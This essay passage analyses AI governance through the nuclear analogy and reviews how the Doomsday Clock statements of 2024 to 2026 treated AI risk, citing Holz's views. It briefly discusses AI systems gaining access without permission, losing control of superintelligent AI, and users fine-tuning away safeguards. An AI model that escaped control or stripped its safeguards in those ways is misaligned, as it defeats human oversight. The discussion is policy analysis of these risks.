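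Their first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. The United States can therefore help other countries with nuclear energy on condition that they avoid those steps. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

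AI models are also software, so anyone can copy one that its developer has released openly, whereas intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges or scientists cross a border. Users can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

Finally, private companies lead the field. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built only two. This is weak evidence that AI is out of control. A single firm can build several models, so the counts do not show how many firms could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, a group the institute had described as very small. Private ownership does not prevent regulation either, and Klyman and Piliero recommend learning from aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, where governments impose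 strict rules on private companies.

The similarity between nuclear weapons and AI that Klyman and Piliero take most seriously is that both need scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialized chips. Together the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Klyman and Piliero conclude that restricting chips can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that once such a model exists, preventing its misuse or spread will be "next to impossible".

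This is a better argument for a pause than Klyman and Piliero allow. If nobody can take back a finished model, governments need to control it before it is trained, and they can do that by restricting chips. Klyman and Piliero prefer to regulate behavior because they expect companies to find loopholes, and they point to Nvidia's repeated circumvention of US export controls on chips. But imperfect controls could still slow down a very large training run, which needs far more chips than a smuggler can easily hide. The controls would become less effective each year as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. They can gain time, as Bengio wanted regulation to do, but they cannot keep a given level of AI out of reach forever.

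Open models make a pause harder to arrange. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many free models were "just one generation behind" the most advanced ones. If only the makers of closed models stopped, open-model developers could use the time to catch up, and anyone could then copy the result. The institute's assurance that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up is weaker if some of them start only one generation behind. Its condition that every key company take part would also have to cover open-model developers.

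AI models are easy to copy, which could also make a race less attractive. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on the race between the United States and China points out that the leading country could share its best model at almost no cost, so that neither side would gain a decisive military advantage. The commentary calls a simple promise to share "naive". Sharing would also put a dangerous model in more hands.

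### The critics' remedies

Klyman and Piliero want agreements about what countries do with AI. They propose that the United States and China promise to limit its use in influence operations, much as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The two countries could warn each other of dangerous incidents or of the start of large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to announce dangerous maneuvers. Governments would be responsible for their companies' conduct, as they are in space. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release, much as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

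Most of this deals with misuse. A promise not to use AI for propaganda binds officials, but not a system that pursues goals nobody intended. The risk assessments and the notice of training runs would help with misalignment risk, and both are close to what the institute had asked labs and governments to set up during the pause. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio also proposed that Washington and Beijing first agree not to use powerful AI in military attacks on each other or to destabilize each other's government and economy, and then bring in other countries.

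Klyman and Piliero also suggest that the two AI powers share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing AI safety technology may be difficult. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Jeffrey Ding found in his research on nuclear safety cooperation that countries need a great deal of trust to share the more complex technologies, because explaining them can expose sensitive information.

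Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, and named Klyman and Piliero among the critics she was answering. She argues that the comparison can be useful despite the differences between the technologies, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Bronson made much the same point to the New York Times in 2023. Hatz's selection criteria mean her sample leans towards people who already found the comparison useful, but her point about failed policies holds regardless.

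Some of the lessons she collected are discouraging for supporters of a pause. Before the atomic bomb existed, Leó Szilárd tried to persuade physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Katja Grace's study. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The lack of a shared idea is as much an obstacle to the talks that Klyman and Piliero recommend as to the pause that the two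 advise against.

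## How the Doomsday Clock statements treated AI after 2023

The Science and Security Board discussed superintelligence and first published its conclusions in the Clock statement of January 23, 2024. Mecklin had not told CJR what those conclusions were.

### AI enters the statement

In its full January 2023 statement, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also published in Russian as *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), the board discussed Russian cyberattacks that had failed to coerce Ukraine, the resilience of Starlink satellites, and the value of drones and precision weapons against tanks. The board did not mention ChatGPT, which had been public for almost two months.

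The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 statement, *A moment of historic danger*, includes AI in the title of its technology section. The board called the advance of generative AI the past year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It wrote that the sophistication of models such as GPT-4 had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risks from further rapid progress. But it called this point "highly contested" and reported the opposing view that such a risk is "highly speculative" and distracts from the harms AI already causes.

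In this section, the board named no experts and neither of the two warnings, though its description fits the people who signed them. Its outline of the dispute resembles that of Goudarzi, who had contrasted hypothetical dangers with obvious ones and quoted Bender on distraction. The board did not say how much weight it gave to either camp. This omission matters because a serious dispute among experts over whether a technology could end civilization is itself a reason to worry.

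The board was more definite about disinformation. It wrote that AI could "vastly accelerate" the corruption of information and so keep the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This treats AI as a threat multiplier, which is how Mecklin had described disruptive technologies in 2020. A month after the statement, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack described harm spreading in much the same way in their comparison with nuclear winter. The board was also worried about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention, and about governments that use AI to monitor and censor their citizens. In a passage that Common Dreams (2024) quoted, it warned that AI tools might help individuals misuse biology.

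The board welcomed the first steps towards regulation, including an executive order by President Biden and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had endorsed. It said governments should next agree on which fields need common rules, such as military and biotechnology applications, and then on the rules themselves. These rules would govern how people use AI, and the board did not propose limiting how powerful a model anyone could train, which the pause letter had called for. The board also criticized Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, for weakening Twitter's defenses against misinformation after buying the company.

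### The launch-button argument

In a short paragraph on existential risk, the board wrote that AI can do physical harm only through "a link to devices that can change the state of the physical world". Its hypothetical example was someone connecting the nuclear launch button to ChatGPT. That would threaten humanity's existence, the board wrote, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI." It then cited a real link, a robot-run laboratory that had used the output of language models to make new materials, and concluded that "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

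The premise about devices is true but not very reassuring. Power grids, factories and hospitals already run on networked computers. A program that can send email can also act through people, by sending them requests or offers of payment. A model that explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen would not need to control any device to contribute to harm, as the board's warning about the misuse of biology implies.

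Two years later, Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, raised a question that complicates the claim that the threat would come from the weapons. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Holz imagined an AI system in nuclear command that hallucinates and ends civilization, and asked, "Is that because of nuclear weapons or is that because of AI?" (Shapira, 2026). He left the question open, but when he discussed climate change, he suggested comparing a world with a given factor to a world without it.

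By that test, the board was wrong to blame the weapons alone. ChatGPT would have nothing to launch without them, but if it were not involved, they would be used only on a person's order. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and AI in the command system raises it to 1.5 percent. AI would then account for a third of the risk, although nuclear weapons would do all the killing. A government that considered only what does the killing would overlook that third, which it could remove by taking AI out of the command system.

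The conclusion about human decisions is the weakest step, because the board wrote as if people always grant access, when a system might gain it without permission. In the interview, Shapira cited the Morris worm, a 1980s program that took down much of the internet because a bug kept it spreading after its author lost control of it. The worm had no goals of its own, and a nuclear command system should be far harder to reach than an ordinary computer on the internet.

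A defender of the board could correctly reply that somebody still decided to build and run the system. The bad decision would then be training the system, as it was in the pause letter, rather than pressing the launch button.

The argument was reasonable about the ChatGPT of January 2024, which could not have broken into a well-defended network by itself. But the board itself said the experts were worried about *further* advances, so an example that uses an existing chatbot does not address their concern.

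### Bronson's "not yet convinced"

Bronson described the board's position more plainly in February 2024, in a remark that Shapira played to Holz. She said the Bulletin had heard leaders of a field call their own technology existential before, "and we should listen". But she added that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", or that AI is more than "a tool that individuals still have control over". She said "we" and referred to debates within the board, so this was more than a private opinion.

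She probably said this at a public discussion with Holz in Chicago on February 6, which the Chicago Maroon reported. She also said there that the Bulletin had been "early to declaring climate change an existential risk", so it had been willing to use the term for something other than nuclear weapons, and its hesitation was specific to AI.

Bronson had signed the pause letter eleven months earlier. Signing it is compatible with being unsure whether a technology threatens civilization, because that uncertainty is a good reason to want time to find out. Shapira complained that "not yet convinced" treats belief as all or nothing. A person can act on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without being convinced it will happen. Holz called the complaint fair but asked for some understanding of how hard it is to make projections in a changing field. He said his own estimate would probably have been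 different five years earlier.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

On January 28, 2025, the board moved the Clock from 90 seconds to midnight to 89. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), lists AI as one of the factors, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The summary of the technology section in *Closer than ever* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) groups AI with drones, hypersonic weapons and activity in space as means of "belligerence".

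Herb Lin, the board's specialist in cyber policy, asked in the press release how far AI should support decisions about nuclear weapons even if a human always makes the final one. This improves on the launch-button argument because it covers a danger that exists even if no one gives AI control. Aguirre and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute had warned of the same danger in the Bulletin in July 2023.

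On January 27, 2026, the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among several "apocalyptic dangers", and in the next sentence calls these dangers "existential risks". This goes further than the 2024 statement, in which the board only reported that some experts considered AI an existential risk. But the board used the term in passing, in a sentence about the failures of political leaders, and gave no argument for the change.

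The 2026 statement said less about misalignment risk than the 2024 statement did. The board's stated worry about language models in 2026 was their doubtful accuracy and their tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. People who fear misalignment are mainly afraid of systems that are very good at pursuing the wrong goal, not systems that do their job badly. In the longer technology section of *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, the board discussed AI in nuclear command, the design of new pathogens, and deepfakes, including AI-generated videos that President Trump had shared. It warned that heavy dependence on "black-box systems" could be dangerous even with a human in every decision. It mentioned "significant public debate" about the potential risks of AI, but no longer reported that respected experts feared for humanity's existence.

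Some passages hardly changed. In both years the board wrote of "chaos, disorder, and dysfunction" in the information ecosystem and of AI's "great potential" to accelerate them, and Lin had used similar words in 2025. The board's view of regulation changed. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, and the board called this a dangerous preference for innovation over safety.

The recommendations for 2026 include talks between the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command, and cooperation to keep people from using AI to create biological threats. The board did not ask anyone to pause or limit the training of models.

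The board did want to stop another technology, mirror life, which would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. It does not yet exist. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create such cells, warning that the cells might escape the normal controls on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants. The board called mirror life a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth" and asked governments to take "all feasible steps" to prevent it.

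So the board is willing to call a technology existential before anyone has built it, based on scientists' warnings, and to support a ban. It may have had good reasons to treat AI differently. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria described a specific biological mechanism, while the extinction statement gives none, and a ban on mirror bacteria would cost few companies money. But the board did not give these reasons, and the hypothetical nature of superintelligence cannot explain the difference, because nobody has made mirror bacteria either.

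### What Holz thinks

Holz told Shapira that the Clock is distinct from his "own personal way of thinking about it." Personally, he would be shocked if the chance of civilization ending from any cause over about a century were below 20 percent, and he thinks 30 or 40 percent is most likely. He takes the end of civilization to mean a world without electricity or functioning governments, in which some people may survive.

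Shapira then asked Holz about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, which Shapira put at about 50 percent. Holz said he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent", with large uncertainties, and that the true figure might be much higher. Shapira later described Holz's figure as the chance that misaligned AI kills everybody, but Holz had given it only for losing control. He was "more fuzzy" on what would happen after that and would not make strong statements that everyone was doomed.

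Shapira pointed out that nobody reading the Clock statements would guess that the board's chair gave such odds, and said the board had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment. "We may not explicitly list it," Holz answered, but he said the board discusses it and that it is one reason the statements call AI a growing concern. He said the alignment problem underlies the calls for regulation and guardrails, adding, "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document." Other board members may have something else in mind. Holz expects the board to be more specific about AI in later years.

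One of his two explanations for the lack of detail is that the board has to publish a single number. It cannot show a range of probabilities on a clock face, so its message has to be simple. This explains why the Clock cannot express doubt about AI, but not why the written statement leaves out misalignment when it includes mirror life and a conspiracy theory about medical beds.

His other explanation is that the board tries to judge what happened in the past year and avoid predictions. He said nuclear history allows something like a real estimate, while AI is surrounded by a "cloud of uncertainty". Holz also sharply disagreed with Shapira's suggestion that the world could muddle through with nuclear weapons at perhaps a 1 percent risk a year. The uncertainty about AI is a fair reason to put nuclear war first. It is a weaker reason to say little about AI, because a very uncertain risk may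 turn out larger or smaller than expected, and because the board's concern about mirror life is also a prediction.

Holz told Shapira, "I would have no problem with a pause," and thought one would likely be better for the world. But he doubted that it was the place "to put all our chips", given the enormous investments in AI and the poor relations between governments. He compared the question to the debate over whether to abolish nuclear weapons or control them. Many people want abolition, but it is unlikely within a year, so they also negotiate limits. For AI, he wanted regulation and safety research in case development continues, and he agreed that governments should prepare now so that they can pause later. His position is closer to the pause letter than any board statement has been, though he shares some of Hinton's doubts about whether a halt is achievable.

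Another member, Jon Wolfsthal, has gone further in public. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". When Shapira read this out, Holz agreed and called it consistent with the Clock statement, in which the board asks governments to act. The two are consistent in calling for action, but the 2026 statement does not say that annihilation is nearly certain.

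### How much the 2023 debate influenced the Clock

The timing suggests that the two warnings had some influence. The January 2023 Clock statement did not mention AI, the warnings came in March and May, and a year later AI led the statement's technology section. The Bulletin, which the board advises, also covered AI heavily in between. In its January 1 newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Goudarzi wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin's digital pages.

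But GPT-4 also came out in March 2023, and a board that reviews each year's technology would almost certainly have covered it without the open letter. The same goes for most of what the board has since written about AI, because disinformation, autonomous weapons and pathogen design would be concerns without any petition. The debate shows most clearly in the two sentences about "respected experts" and their critics, since without public warnings the board would have had no such dispute to report. It probably also prompted the launch-button paragraph, which reads like a reply to people who fear extinction. Neither passage is in the 2026 statement.

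Mecklin is a possible link between the extinction statement and the 2024 Clock statement. He answered CJR's questions about the extinction statement in June 2023 and is listed as editor of the Clock statement published seven months later. The Clock statement's phrase "highly contested" is close to what he had told CJR about superintelligence. But he also edited the 2023 Clock statement, so his role alone cannot explain why AI appeared in 2024. No public record shows whether he drafted the passage or only corrected its grammar.

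The clock settings show even less influence. In 2024 the board left the hands at 90 seconds. The press release by Starkey (2024) cited the war in Ukraine, spending on nuclear arsenals and the hottest year on record before it mentioned the life sciences and other disruptive technologies. Bronson said that "the risks of last year continue with unabated ferocity", according to The Hill's *Doomsday Clock freezes at 90 seconds to midnight*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned readers not to take the unchanged time as a sign that international security had improved. If nothing important had improved, the board did not think the year's most significant development in disruptive technology justified moving the hands even one second. The board moved them one second in 2025, but Holz said that the factors behind the decision, including AI, "were not new in 2024", as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's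 *Atomic scientists adjust 'Doomsday Clock' closer than ever to midnight* reported.

The clock's four-second move in 2026 has the strongest link to AI of any of its moves, but AI was only one of many causes. AI Frontiers overstated its role by attributing the move to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. The board blamed a failure of leadership among increasingly aggressive and nationalistic powers. Before its paragraph on language models, it described three regional conflicts involving nuclear-armed states, setbacks in climate policy, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Holz said that groups of experts prepare for the board's decision by writing papers on their own fields and presenting them to the others, and that in recent years the biologists' presentation has always been the most terrifying.
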